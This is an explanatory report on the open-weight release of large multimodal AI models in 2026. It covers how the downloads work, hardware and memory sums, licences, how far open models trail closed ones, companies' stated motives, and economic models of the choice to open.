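# Open release of large multimodal AI models by companies: motives, licences and safety consequences

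## What a company releases when it opens a large multimodal model

An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download, run and alter. In 2026 several companies released open-weight models of roughly a trillion parameters or more that take in pictures, and in one case sound, as well as text. The companies include Moonshot AI in China, Meta and Thinking Machines Lab in the United States, and Mistral AI in France. A company that releases such a model gives up most of its control over who uses it and for what. People disagree about why companies do this, how much their licences really permit and how much danger the releases add. Much of the disagreement depends on exactly what a company releases.

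### What the download holds

A neural network turns an input into an output by multiplying and adding it with a long series of stored numbers called weights. A model's parameter count is roughly the number of its weights. During training, a cluster of computers runs the network over a huge body of material, compares its predictions with the real continuation, and adjusts each weight to reduce the error. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer, reports in *Inkling* that Thinking Machines Lab's model of that name was trained on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video, a token being a small piece of data such as part of a word. What the network learns is stored in the weights, so anyone with a copy of them can run the model. They can also change its behaviour by fine-tuning, which means training it further on new data.

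Most companies post their weights on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. A typical download contains the weight files, a configuration file that describes the network's layout, a table for splitting text into tokens, a licence, and a model card (a short document on the model's design, test results and limits). The software that runs the model is usually public and comes separately.

The release leaves out the training data and much of the training code. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026), the data came from public sources, third parties and synthetic generation. The company discloses little else about the data's origin, and Willison found "almost nothing of interest" in the separate document on training data. This practice is common. The European Open Source AI Index's *Mistral Large 3*, an entry on Mistral's previous flagship, records no information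 on the data for either stage of training. AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* points out that without the data and code, outsiders cannot audit the data for bias, judge the copyright exposure or reproduce the model.

The released weights do not include the safeguards that a company runs on its own servers, such as filters and account bans. Thinking Machines Lab advises developers to add their own filters.

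An open-weight model is not necessarily open-source. In the strict sense, open-source AI requires the freedom to use, study, modify and share a system, and enough information about its data and code to do so in practice. AI Central gives the example of OLMo, for which the research institute AI2 publishes the training data, training code and evaluation methods along with the weights. An open-source software licence alone does not meet this standard. Mistral Large 3 is released under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence, but its training data remains undisclosed.

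With a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, the weights stay on servers controlled by the developer or its partners, and the public sends requests to those servers. People often use open-weight models over the internet too, but other companies, called hosts, can serve them. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) lists seven outside platforms that sold access on the day of release. A model family can also change from closed to open, as when Meta launched Muse Spark as a closed model in April 2026 and released the weights of an open version in October.

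### Text, images and sound

A multimodal model handles more than one kind of data, but it need not produce the same kinds it accepts. Inkling, for example, accepts text, images and audio but returns only text.

The model converts text, pictures and sound into a common format called embeddings, which are lists of numbers. Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* (2026) describes the steps. Software cuts a picture into small patches, and a few simple layers turn each patch into an embedding. For sound, the software takes slices of a tenth of a second, measures how much energy each slice has at different pitches, sorts the measurements into a fixed set of levels, and looks up an embedding for each level. The main network then processes text, picture and sound together. A user can photograph a label and ask about it, or play a recording and ask what the speaker does for a living.

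The components that process images can be a very small part of the model. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 401 million are in its vision encoder.

Image and voice generators, the source of the fake photographs and cloned voices that figure in public debate, are a different class of model. Meta, for instance, has a separate model for images, Muse Image. Inkling can't produce photographs or voice recordings, but it can write code that draws. Willison had it write the code for a vector drawing of a pelican on a bicycle. Inkling's risks are mostly those of a language model that can also process images and audio.

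### Why a trillion parameters can run at all

All four of the large models compared below use a mixture of experts. An ordinary ("dense") network uses every weight to process every token. In a mixture of experts, many of the layers contain a large number of parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small component called a router picks a few of them for each token. Inkling's router picks 6 of 256 experts, and 2 more shared experts work on every token, so only 41 billion of the model's 975 billion parameters (about 4%) are active at a time.

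Using only some of the experts for each token makes the model faster and reduces computation, which depends on the number of active parameters. The model still needs enough memory for all its parameters, because the next token may need different experts.

The memory sum is simple enough to do by hand. Thinking Machines Lab distributes Inkling in a format called BF16, which uses 16 bits, or 2 bytes, for each weight:

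975 billion × 2 bytes = 1,950 billion bytes, or about 1.95 TB.

It also offers a quantised version. Quantisation means storing each weight with fewer bits, at some cost in accuracy. At 4 bits, or half a byte:

975 billion × 0.5 bytes = 487.5 billion bytes, or about 0.49 TB.

The developer's stated memory requirements are 2 TB for the full version and 600 GB for the quantised one. The first figure is almost exactly the size of the weights alone. The second is 23% more than the weights would take up at 4 bits each. Most of the difference arises because the 4-bit format, NVFP4, stores an extra 8-bit scaling factor for every 16 weights, which brings the total to about 4.5 bits per weight, or 0.55 TB. The remainder has to cover any parts of the network kept at higher precision and the intermediate results that the software holds for each conversation. Long conversations or many simultaneous users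 require more memory.

The full version needs eight of Nvidia's B300 data-centre chips or sixteen of the older H200s. The quantised version needs four B300s or eight H200s. Both are far beyond a home computer but well within the reach of a company, a university or anyone who rents the chips. Hugging Face offers a ready-made set-up for Inkling-Small, a smaller sibling with 276 billion parameters, at $22 an hour.

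The minimum hardware needed to run a large model is also falling. Meta advertises that Muse Spark Open, with 816 billion parameters, runs on two Apple Mac Studio desktop computers with 512 GB of memory each. At 2 bytes per weight the model would need 1.63 TB and would not fit, so the desktop version must use no more than about ten bits per weight. The model also runs faster because it uses only 42 billion of its weights for each token. Meta puts the memory speed of each machine at 1.2 TB per second. At one byte per weight, reading the active weights takes about 0.035 seconds per token, while reading all 816 billion would take about 0.7 seconds, which is too slow for most purposes.

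Further compression is possible, but the model loses accuracy. Hugging Face reports that the company Unsloth has compressed Inkling to nominally 1 bit per weight. That version is 86% smaller, which would bring it to around 0.27 TB, and it keeps only about 74% of the original's accuracy in picking the most likely next token. It may still be useful for some tasks, but the developer's published test scores no longer apply to it.

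### The main releases of 2026

The table gives the developers' own parameter counts and licence names.

| Model | Weights released | Total parameters | Active per token | Input and output | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | Text, images and video in; text out | Kimi K3 License |
| Inkling (Thinking Machines Lab) | 15 July 2026 | 975 billion | 41 billion | Text, images and audio in; text out | Apache 2.0 |
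| Muse Spark Open (Meta) | 15 October 2026 | 816 billion | 42 billion | "Natively multimodal"; announcement lists no input types | Muse Model License |
| Mistral Large 4 (Mistral AI) | 29 October 2026 | 1.05 trillion | 49 billion | Text and images in; text out | Mistral Ecosystem Open-Weight License |

The figures for Kimi K3 come from its model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. The card's summary table lists only text and images as inputs, but the card also describes video understanding and reports scores on video tests, so video belongs in this report's entry for the model. The investor Tunguz dates the launch to 16 July, but the card cites scores from 23 July, so the weights may have been released some days after the launch. Moonshot wrote the licence itself, though secondary accounts often give it another name. The difference matters because, unlike a standard licence such as Apache 2.0,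 Moonshot's requires some large companies to make a separate agreement.

Mistral Large 4 uses 49 billion parameters on each token inside its main network, or 52 billion counting the embeddings and the output layer, which turn tokens into numbers and back (Cornelißen, 2026, *Mistral Large 4*). Sources therefore give different figures for its active parameters. The developer's documentation, Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4*, gives 49 billion. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, gives 52 billion, and the model's Hugging Face address ends in "A52B". Mistral opened a preview on its own servers on 6 October and released the weights on 29 October, after three more weeks of training, so either date could be given for the release.

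In early November, Moonshot posted the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a successor to K3, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Like K3, it has about 3 trillion parameters, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*.

Some important releases are much smaller. Google DeepMind's Gemma 4, released in April, includes a version with 31 billion parameters, about a thirtieth of Inkling's size. At 4 bits per weight, this version takes up about 16 GB, which fits on a good home computer. AI Central lists Gemma 4's licence as Apache 2.0, but the research group Epoch AI's database lists it as "restricted use", the same label it gives the older Gemma 2. The database entry may be out of date.

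### How far open models trail closed ones

The measured gap in capability between open-weight models and the best closed ones is only months. A release can therefore give everyone abilities that are slightly behind the newest, but still recent enough to matter.

Epoch AI's latest overall estimate, published on 29 May 2026, is that the best open-weight models trail the best models of any kind by four months on average. The estimate uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one scale. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, the researchers took the highest-scoring open-weight model then available and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. They counted the days between the two dates and averaged the results.

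The estimated lag depends on how "not significantly better" is defined. Index scores are uncertain, so the researchers recomputed them many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. They counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the resamples, which is a generous test. When they required the open model's best estimate to be strictly higher, the lag grew to six months.

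Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released on 20 April, shows why the choice matters. It scored 151.6, between OpenAI's GPT-5 of August 2025 (150.0) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro of November 2025 (153.5). But the uncertainty range for K2.6 runs from about 148 to 159, which includes the score of GPT-5.5, released three days later. The average gap between open and closed models was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

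Epoch AI gives two reasons why the true gap is probably larger. Closed developers do not always release their strongest models, and an index of public scores leaves out models that outsiders have not tested. Open models also tend to do worse on private benchmarks, which use unpublished questions, perhaps because their developers tune harder for the public ones. *How far behind are open models*, a separate analysis of 17 benchmarks, likewise found a longer lag on private benchmarks (8 to 10 months) than on public ones (4 to 6 months).

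Kimi K3 may be an example of this. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a public coding test, Moonshot reports 88.3% for K3, level with the closed models Claude Fable 5 (88.0%) and GPT-5.6 Sol (88.8%). On FrontierCode 2.0, a private coding test, Cornelißen reports 17.3% for K3 and 46% for Claude Opus 5.5. Opus 5.5 is newer than Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which explains some of the difference but seems unlikely to explain all of it.

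The May estimate predates every model in the table, and more recent figures cover only single fields. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, puts open models about seven months behind in September 2026 on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built furniture, and six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities as of October. The UK's AI Security Institute found a gap of four to seven months in cyber capabilities, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). The best open-weight models are probably between four and ten months behind the best closed models on sale, with the lower figures coming from public tests and lenient rules.

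## The reasons companies give

Companies that release weights usually explain why in launch posts, open letters and interviews. Most give several reasons, and the reasons fall into six types.

| Type of reason | The claim | Developers that make it |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | Free weights attract developers and can turn a model into the standard that others build on | Meta, Alibaba |
| Sales of something else | The company earns its money elsewhere, so a free model costs it little or helps it sell | Meta (in 2024), Alibaba |
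| Independence | Nobody should have to rely on a rival's closed model | Meta, Mistral, Thinking Machines Lab |
| National competition | If one country does not supply the open models that the world uses, another will | Meta, OpenAI |
| Research and recruitment | Outsiders find faults and improvements, and good engineers want others to see their work | DeepSeek, Moonshot, Thinking Machines Lab |
| Principle | Wide access to AI is good in itself, or safer than leaving it with a few companies | Meta, OpenAI, Thinking Machines Lab |

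Companies can easily give reasons they don't act on, so it helps to look at what each one did afterwards. Meta is the most useful case because between 2024 and 2026 it gave away its best models, then stopped, then gave away some models again, while its stated ideals barely changed.

### Meta

Meta's open-weight strategy began in February 2023 with Llama, a family of language models. Nolan (2026) recounts in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* that Llama gave Meta influence over what other developers built, while rivals earned more by selling access to closed models.

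In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, defended the strategy in an open letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. Much of his argument was commercial. Meta did not rely on selling access to models, so giving Llama away cost it little revenue. Apple's rules for iPhone apps had constrained Meta for years, and Zuckerberg did not want the company's next products to depend on another firm's closed system. He also expected competition to stay close, writing that opening a model "isn't giving away a massive advantage over the next best models" (quoted in Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?*).

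The letter also made a safety argument. Governments and large institutions have more computing power than criminals do. If everyone has models of about the same generation, institutions can run more of them for longer, and so keep criminals in check. The argument depends on access staying roughly equal, which open release promotes.

In an April 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Zuckerberg had already said that Meta would hold back a model if some qualitative change in its abilities made release irresponsible.

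That exception became more prominent a year later. Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, a letter that Zuckerberg signed on 30 July 2025, promised to spread the benefits of superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) as broadly as possible, but warned that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Nolan (2025) took this as a sign that Meta might be preparing to scale back its open releases.

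The letter cited only safety as a reason for caution, but Meta's business was changing too. Llama 4, released in April 2025, had disappointed most users. In June Meta spent $14.3 billion on a 49% stake in Scale AI, a data company, and hired Scale's co-founder Alexandr Wang as chief AI officer. Wang's new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs, began to favour proprietary models that Meta could charge for, according to The Star's *Five takeaways from Zuckerberg’s 6,500-word manifesto on AI* (2026). That weakened the commercial case for open release that Zuckerberg had made in 2024.

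Meta's Superintelligence Lab released its first model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026 without its weights. At first people could use it only in Meta's own apps, apart from a private preview for selected partners. *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* (Kahn, 2026) called this more proprietary than the paid models of Meta's rivals. Meta said it hoped to open later versions. *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (Ars Technica, 2026) reported that Zuckerberg promised on the day of the release that the Muse family would include "new open source models".

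Wang has since cited danger rather than money as the reason. Muse Spark "triggered some high risk areas in the course of early training", he told Bloomberg, according to Telecomlive's *Meta’s highest paid employee Alexandr Wang ‘admits’ the company’s previous AI policy*. He named biological risk in particular and said that other labs were meeting the same problem. In its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, Meta judged the remaining risk acceptable for deployment inside Meta AI, its assistant, where the safeguards on its own servers apply. The model could still be too risky to release as a download.

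#### The August essay

On 10 August 2026 Meta changed direction again and released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter multimodal model that fits on a computer with a single graphics card. Meta made it by distillation, training it on the outputs of another model, Muse Spark. In *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, Willison (2026) welcomed its Apache 2.0 licence as an improvement on "the janky Llama licenses of old". Meta also promised to open Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market.

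The same day, Zuckerberg published Meta's 6,500-word essay *The Future is for Everyone*, which argues that AI is safest when no person, company or government has much more of it than the rest. He asks the reader to imagine that only one person has a superintelligent lawyer. That person would win in court even when wrong, but if everyone had such a lawyer, cases would again be decided on their merits. He says that the sole owner of a superhuman hacking system could likewise break into almost anything, but that if everyone had one, owners of computer systems would use it to find and repair their own weaknesses.

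The analogy with hacking is weaker than the one with lawyers. The two sides in a lawsuit meet before a judge at the same time, whereas an attacker can pick the one hospital that has not yet installed its security patches. The essay partly answers this by repeating the 2024 argument that police and armed forces will have more computing power than criminals, so they can get more out of the same models. It adds that they will sometimes also have more advanced models, which assumes that some models stay closed.

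In the essay, Zuckerberg also argues that the United States and its allies should supply the best open models, because open models will account for a large share of AI use worldwide. He says American labs face restrictions on training data that foreign labs do not, and he wants the US government to loosen them. He defends distillation on the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe". He opposes restricting foreign open models because he thinks that would leave Americans with worse AI and concentrate power. He also opposes any policy that would slow American releases, even by a month. Instead, he proposes that labs give the government copies of a model during training, so that the government can start repairing critical systems.

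The essay is much less specific about Meta's own plans. It says that Meta "will resume releasing some open source models soon", but not which models or how long after launch. It also announces that Meta's board of directors will approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether each model meets them.

Very little of the argument requires open weights. The essay's main means of spreading AI is a personal agent that Meta runs, with a free version for billions of people and an auction for those who want to pay for more computing power. Its users have access to a powerful AI but cannot run it elsewhere, inspect it or change it. Meta could therefore keep every promise about "delivering superintelligence to everyone" without releasing any more weights.

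In 2024, Zuckerberg argued that opening a model gives little away because competitors are close behind. In the 2026 essay, he again observes that rivals copy innovations within months, but concludes that "even a two-month advantage is incredibly valuable". He is writing about countries rather than companies. If the point also holds for companies, it is a reason to keep the newest model closed and open an older one.

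The essay also says little about how Meta would pay for this. The trade publication PPC Land counted 23 uses of "balance of power" and none of "advertising", although advertising brings Meta $59.36 billion a quarter. Unlike the 2024 letter it succeeds, the essay doesn't explain why giving models away makes financial sense for Meta, though statements of philosophy normally leave out the business.

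Reporters offered their own explanations. eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI* (2026) suggests that Meta wants to attract developers, shape standards and strengthen its apps and devices. Nolan adds that Meta may have wanted to regain momentum, reassure investors and gain a political argument for government support. These guesses are reasonable, but neither article cites internal documents or company sources for them.

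#### Muse Wonder and Muse Spark Open

In August Meta spoke of opening Muse Spark within weeks, and it took a little over nine weeks. In the meantime it launched stronger models, starting with Muse Spark 1.3 in early September. Meta would not say whether it would open that version, according to Constantin (2026), in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*. On 12 October it launched Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, which Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) calls "our most capable models". Meta offers them through a paid interface for developers and its coding product.

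Muse Spark Open followed three days later. Its announcement gives no version number, but the file name of its title picture refers to 1.2. The model Meta had promised as its most advanced was therefore probably two releases behind its newest when it became available to download. Meta nevertheless wrote on the day of release that "we want everyone to have access to the best models".

Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, reports, citing Bloomberg, that Meta generally does not release its most advanced technology openly, for reasons of security and performance, but wants to keep offering good open alternatives. The Chinese technology site IT之家 attributes the same position to Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, in the headline *Meta首席AI官汪滔：不会开源最强模型，但会继续发布优秀开源模型* (2026). This is the clearest description of Meta's policy at the end of 2026, which is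 to sell its best model and give away a good but somewhat older one.

Kitson contrasts this policy with a podcast in which Zuckerberg suggested that it could be dangerous for competitors to keep their most powerful models secret. According to the August essay, too, the most dangerous course is for labs to train powerful models and keep them "for themselves". Meta can fairly reply that it has not kept Muse Wonder for itself, because it sells access to the model. But OpenAI and Anthropic also sell access to powerful models, so they can give the same reply. The essay's warning then applies only to models that a lab uses internally and offers to nobody.

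The national argument has held up better. Meta said that its model rivals and in some cases beats the leading Chinese open models (*Meta unveils new ‘open’ AI model to rival Chinese competition*, The Straits Times, 2026). In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, Lambert (2026) less generously describes American open models as "behind but relevant", but adds that without Muse Spark Open and Beam, a model from the American company Reflection, more than twenty Chinese open models would have been better than the best Western one. He roughly estimates that the week's releases halved the gap between the best American and Chinese models. The model Meta released was no longer its best, but a company can lead in open models without opening its best one. So Meta can pursue American leadership while keeping Muse Wonder closed, at least until a Chinese company opens something that an older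 Muse model can't match.

### Thinking Machines Lab

Thinking Machines, the maker of Inkling, justifies open release mostly by its benefits to users. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* argues that knowledge of what AI should do "lives with the people doing the work", so those people should be able to shape their models directly. Every model carries the assumptions of those who trained it, and open weights let others inspect and revise them. The company adds that without strong open models, training expertise could become concentrated in a few labs, leaving everyone else less able to understand or govern the technology. It also argues that open weights help research, since outsiders know how easily training against harmful requests can be undone only because they could study such weights directly.

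This reasoning suits the company's business. It sells a service called Tinker, which lets customers fine-tune models on the company's servers using their own data, training loop and loss function (the measure of error that training is meant to reduce). Releasing a free model for people to customise is good advertising for Tinker. The post does not give this as a reason for opening Inkling. It presents Tinker as a safety measure, a stage between ordinary access over the internet and full release. The company can watch how people use the model, keep its safeguards running and cut off anyone who abuses it.

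According to the post, this arrangement "still captures most of the benefits of openness". But if customers can customise a hosted model almost as well as a downloaded one, and at less risk to others, customisation is a weak reason to publish the weights. A hosted service still can't give customers a copy to run on private machines, which nobody can withdraw or make more expensive. The post says that anyone can "own, run, and customize" Inkling, but its case for open weights is mostly about customising and includes little about owning.

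The company behind Inkling released it after concluding from safety tests that release was unlikely to add material risk beyond what existing open-weight models pose. The tests included a version trained not to refuse harmful requests. The company also says that Inkling is not among the most capable models available. This justification depends on what others have already released, so it would not cover a model more capable than every other open one.

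The company accepts this. Its rule is to choose "the most open option the evidence supports" at each step, and the steps need not end in release. It has not yet said what evidence would justify moving to the next step, but it plans to publish criteria. The company has acted consistently with the rule so far, but it has not yet had to apply it to a hard case, such as a model that is valuable to sell and also more dangerous than anything already available to download.

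### Mistral, OpenAI and Nvidia

Mistral's main argument for open release is independence. When it released its first model in September 2023, it presented open models as an alternative to an emerging oligopoly in AI. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, has since argued that European companies and governments in particular should be able to run AI on machines they control. Open weights serve this aim because a French ministry, for example, can run its own copy of a model without relying on the goodwill of an American supplier.

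Unlike Meta in 2024, Mistral depends on its models for income. In February 2024 it launched the first Mistral Large as a closed model and sold access through its own platform and Microsoft's cloud, even though it was campaigning against dependence on American technology. It later released Mistral Large 3 under Apache 2.0, then put Large 4 under a licence of its own. Throughout, Mistral kept the goal of European independence while revising how much it held back to sell.

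OpenAI also changed its position, but from closed to open. It released the weights of its language model GPT-2 in 2019, then kept its next several generations closed. In January 2025, days after the Chinese company DeepSeek startled the industry with its open model R1, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in an online question session that his company had been on the wrong side of history about open source. He added that not all his colleagues agreed and that it was not the company's top priority. In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of text-only models, under the Apache 2.0 licence.

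Altman justified gpt-oss partly by OpenAI's founding mission to benefit all of humanity, and partly by a wish for the world to build on American technology and democratic values. The mission dates from 2015, so it cannot explain why OpenAI opened models in 2025 and not in 2022. Competition from China is a more plausible explanation, since it was new and Altman himself cited the national concern. Two days after gpt-oss, OpenAI launched GPT-5, a stronger, closed model.

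Nvidia is unusual because it sells the chips on which most companies train and run their models. It publishes its Nemotron models along with much of their training data, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, calls open innovation the foundation of progress in AI. Open releases also serve Nvidia's commercial interest, because companies that download models need chips to run them. Either motive could explain the releases, so they can't show which matters more to Nvidia.

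### DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba

In a July 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet Waves, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that keeping a model closed gives only temporary protection when technology is moving fast. He said a company's lasting advantage is its team and what the team learns, so it gives up little by publishing. He added that openness helps attract engineers, who are proud when others follow their work, and called it more a matter of culture than of commerce. He also said that DeepSeek would not switch to closed models.

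This attitude was easier for DeepSeek than for most companies, because it grew out of Liang's hedge fund, High-Flyer, and did not depend on income from its models. In line with what Liang had said, it released the weights of V3 in December 2024 and of R1 in January 2025. R1 made the company famous around the world.

Moonshot was known for a closed chatbot, Kimi, until it released the weights of Kimi K2 in July 2025. Justin Wong, an engineer at the company, listed the reasons in a personal blog post soon afterwards. The first was reputation, since K2 would have drawn much less attention as a closed service. Wong also pointed to unpaid work by outsiders, who had quickly produced compressed versions of the model and made it run on other hardware. The last reason was that open weights impose discipline, because a company can't hide a mediocre model behind a polished product and others must be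 able to reproduce its published results.

Moonshot has kept to the policy with its later flagships, K3 and K3.1 Pro. Reputation comes from wide use, and K3's special licence terms for large companies let Moonshot ask for payment where that use becomes a large business.

Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, is also China's largest cloud computing provider. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that large models would become the operating systems of the future and that Alibaba wanted Qwen to be the Android of the AI era. Google gives Android away to phone makers and earns money from the services around it. Alibaba can likewise hope that companies building on Qwen will rent its servers. Alibaba also launched Qwen3-Max, then its largest model, in September 2025, but did not release the weights.

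Many foreign companies hesitate to send their data to servers in China, a problem that Chinese developers mention less often. Open weights help with this too, because the companies can run the model themselves or pay a host in their own country. The developer gains users it could hardly have won as customers, though it may earn nothing from them.

### What a stated reason can prove

Some of the principles companies cite cannot explain why they open or close their models, because the same principles have accompanied both choices. In July 2025, when Meta was about to close its models, Zuckerberg wrote of putting power in people's hands. He wrote of it again in August 2026, when Meta was about to reopen some. OpenAI has kept the same mission while releasing open models, closed models and now both. These principles may still be sincere. A company can keep its aim and change its mind about the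 means, and it has good reason to do so if it thinks its newest model is dangerous.

Claims about money are easier to check. If Zuckerberg's 2024 commercial argument was a real reason, Meta should have become more reluctant to release its models openly once it began selling access to them, and it did. But Wang's safety explanation also fits. Meta turned to paid models in 2025, and its tests raised safety concerns while it was training the first of them, so the two possible causes appeared at almost the same time.

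The release of Muse Spark Open is also consistent with both explanations. Meta opened the model once it had something better to sell, as a company protecting its revenue would. But Meta also gave the open version extra safety training, which takes time, so caution could have caused the same delay. Opening a model while it was still the best Meta had to sell would be strong evidence of principle. If Meta instead kept a model closed after its own tests had found it safe to open, the commercial explanation would be much more plausible.

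In the August essay, the company asks the US government for looser rules on training data and no delays to releases, so it has a strong reason to present its models as a national asset. Wong's blog post is more convincing evidence of motive because the first reason it gives, a wish for fame, is unflattering to Moonshot and so unlikely to have been invented. It is still one engineer's view, and Moonshot's management may have had other reasons.

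Stated reasons are an even weaker guide to future releases. Of the statements here, only Liang's assurance that DeepSeek would not turn to closed models comes close to a promise, and he gave it in an interview, so it isn't binding. Meta said it would release "some" models, and Thinking Machines Lab made each release depend on new evidence. A business that builds on an open-weight model can keep its copy, but it has no assurance that the developer will publish the next model.

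## What economic models and market data say about those reasons

Economists mostly set aside what companies say about openness and ask how they benefit from it. If companies release models when it is profitable and withhold them when it isn't, their commercial reasons become more believable, and we need their principles less to explain what they do.

### Free models and paid complements

Two products are complements if people use them together, like printers and ink. When printers get cheaper, more people buy them and then need ink, so a company that sells ink can afford to sell printers at a loss. An AI model needs chips to run on, a data centre to hold the chips and an application that people want to use. A company that sells any of these can gain from a free model.

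The gain has to outweigh what the company gives up. Releasing a finished model pays if

extra profit on the complement > profit lost on selling access + value of exclusivity lost

Exclusivity is worth what the company gains when rivals don't have the model, such as better products than theirs. The formula leaves out the cost of training because that money is gone whether or not the company releases the model. Matt Garman, the head of Amazon's cloud business, said in 2025, "If I spent billions to build it, I wouldn't give it away", according to RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models*. Strictly, that expense is a reason not to build the model in the first place.

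A chip maker such as Nvidia meets the condition most easily, because it gains chip sales and earns little from selling access to models.

It is less obvious why an advertising platform would release its models. Meta can use its models in its own apps without releasing them, so it gains from release only if outsiders improve the models or if release hurts rivals. Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj (2025), in *Old Moats for New Models*, expect a few large companies to dominate AI, and suggest that the best hope for open models may be a "rogue" giant that uses openness as a weapon against the others. This describes Meta in 2024 quite well, when it sold no access to its models and so had little to lose by releasing them.

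A cloud company could gain or lose money overall by releasing a model openly. Companies that build on Alibaba's Qwen models can run them on Amazon's or Microsoft's servers, so Alibaba captures only part of the demand for computing that the models create. Alibaba also sells access to Qwen itself, and open release reduces those sales somewhat.

A company that makes most of its money by selling access to its models, such as Anthropic, would give up that income by releasing them openly, and it has no large complementary business to make up the loss. It should therefore keep its models closed, except perhaps those so old or weak that few customers would pay for them.

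### What Moonshot gives up

Moonshot does not fit this argument well. It sells access to its Kimi models and has no sizeable chip, advertising or cloud business, yet it releases its best models openly.

Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, recorded the prices on 27 July, the day the K3 weights came out. OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests to many different hosts, already listed seven providers for K3. Most charged the same as Moonshot: $3 per million input tokens (the text a customer sends) and $15 per million output tokens (the text the model writes). A job with 1 million input tokens and 200,000 output tokens therefore costs

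1 × $3 + 0.2 × $15 = $6.

If Moonshot serves the job, it receives the $6 and pays for the computing. If another host serves it, that host receives the $6, and Moonshot gets nothing unless the two have an agreement. K3's licence requires larger hosting businesses to have one.

As an illustration, if the computing for a $6 job costs $3 and a host pays Moonshot 10% of its sales, Moonshot makes $3 on a job it serves itself and $0.60 on one the host serves. Moonshot therefore loses $2.40 on each job that moves to the host, but gains $0.60 on each job it would never have won itself, such as one from a European bank that won't send data to China. Release pays for itself only if the hosts bring in more than four new jobs for each one they take. Without the 10%, new jobs on other companies' servers earn Moonshot nothing directly, so any gain has to come from reputation, recruitment or later sales.

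Real bills can be much lower than list prices suggest. *SciExam for ENSO* (2026), a test of whether AI agents can build climate models, reports that its main K3 run used 120.3 million input tokens. At $3 per million, the input alone would have cost $361. The actual bill, including output, was $43.69, because the host had already processed and stored 99.2% of the input, and hosts charge less to reuse stored text. The $6 is the price of a job made up of new text.

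Competition among hosts should push the price down towards the cost of computing, but on the first day it mostly hadn't. The hosts may have been paying Moonshot a share, K3 may be expensive to run, or the hosts may have copied the launch price until they knew their own costs, and the listed prices don't show which.

### Formal models of when companies open up

Leisten's *Open (?) AI* (2025) turns the complements argument into a mathematical model, as summarised in Jamison and Yu's *Competing for the Future of AI* (2026). In it, a developer gives its AI model away and earns money from a complementary service such as hosting. Opening pays when the service is profitable enough and outside applications increase demand for it.

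Habibi (2025) treats the choice as a trade-off between faster technical progress, which openness encourages, and immediate income. The main prediction is that companies are most likely to open their language model if they own a middling share of the applications that could use one, and less likely if their share is very small or very large. A plausible reason is that a company with few applications gains little from better technology, while one that owns nearly all of them leaves few outsiders to improve it. In data on past releases, Habibi also finds that large technology companies open more than others, and that companies are less likely to open a model the further it is ahead of its rivals. Meta's current practice of selling its newest model and releasing an older one fits this last finding.

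Customers can also become reluctant to switch models. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies a developer that sets its model's fee and degree of openness, and a customer that builds an application on the model. In a second period, a rival offers a competing model. By then the customer has learned how to get good results from the first model, which makes staying cheaper. Openness helps the customer adapt the first model, but the published tools and methods also make the rival's model easier to adopt.

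The developer's best strategy depends on how much the customer learns:

- If learning is weak, the customer will leave anyway. The developer opens fully and charges a high fee while it can.
- With more learning, keeping the customer becomes worthwhile. The developer still charges a high fee but restricts openness, so that switching stays hard.
- If learning is strong, the developer cuts its fee to get the customer deeply invested. It can then afford to be more open again, though not fully.

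A fully open developer may thus be one that expects to lose its customers, although launch posts present openness as generosity. In the economic model, a regulator that forces the third kind of developer to open fully can leave society worse off. The rival becomes so attractive that the developer stops trying to keep the customer and raises its fee, and the customer then invests less. This problem can disappear if the customer's experience carries over to the rival's AI model.

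Xu and colleagues assume that the developer collects a fee for every use, even when the model is fully open. But a company that downloads Inkling under Apache 2.0 pays Thinking Machines Lab nothing, so the results apply better to hosted services and licences that require payment than to free downloads.

Regulators can also influence the choice by defining what counts as open. *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu et al., 2025) describes developers who can choose any degree of openness and adjust it in response to a legal threshold and penalties. Unlike simpler economic models, it can therefore represent a company that releases a partly open AI model and deliberately stops short of the open-source standard.

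#### An attempt to measure the gains

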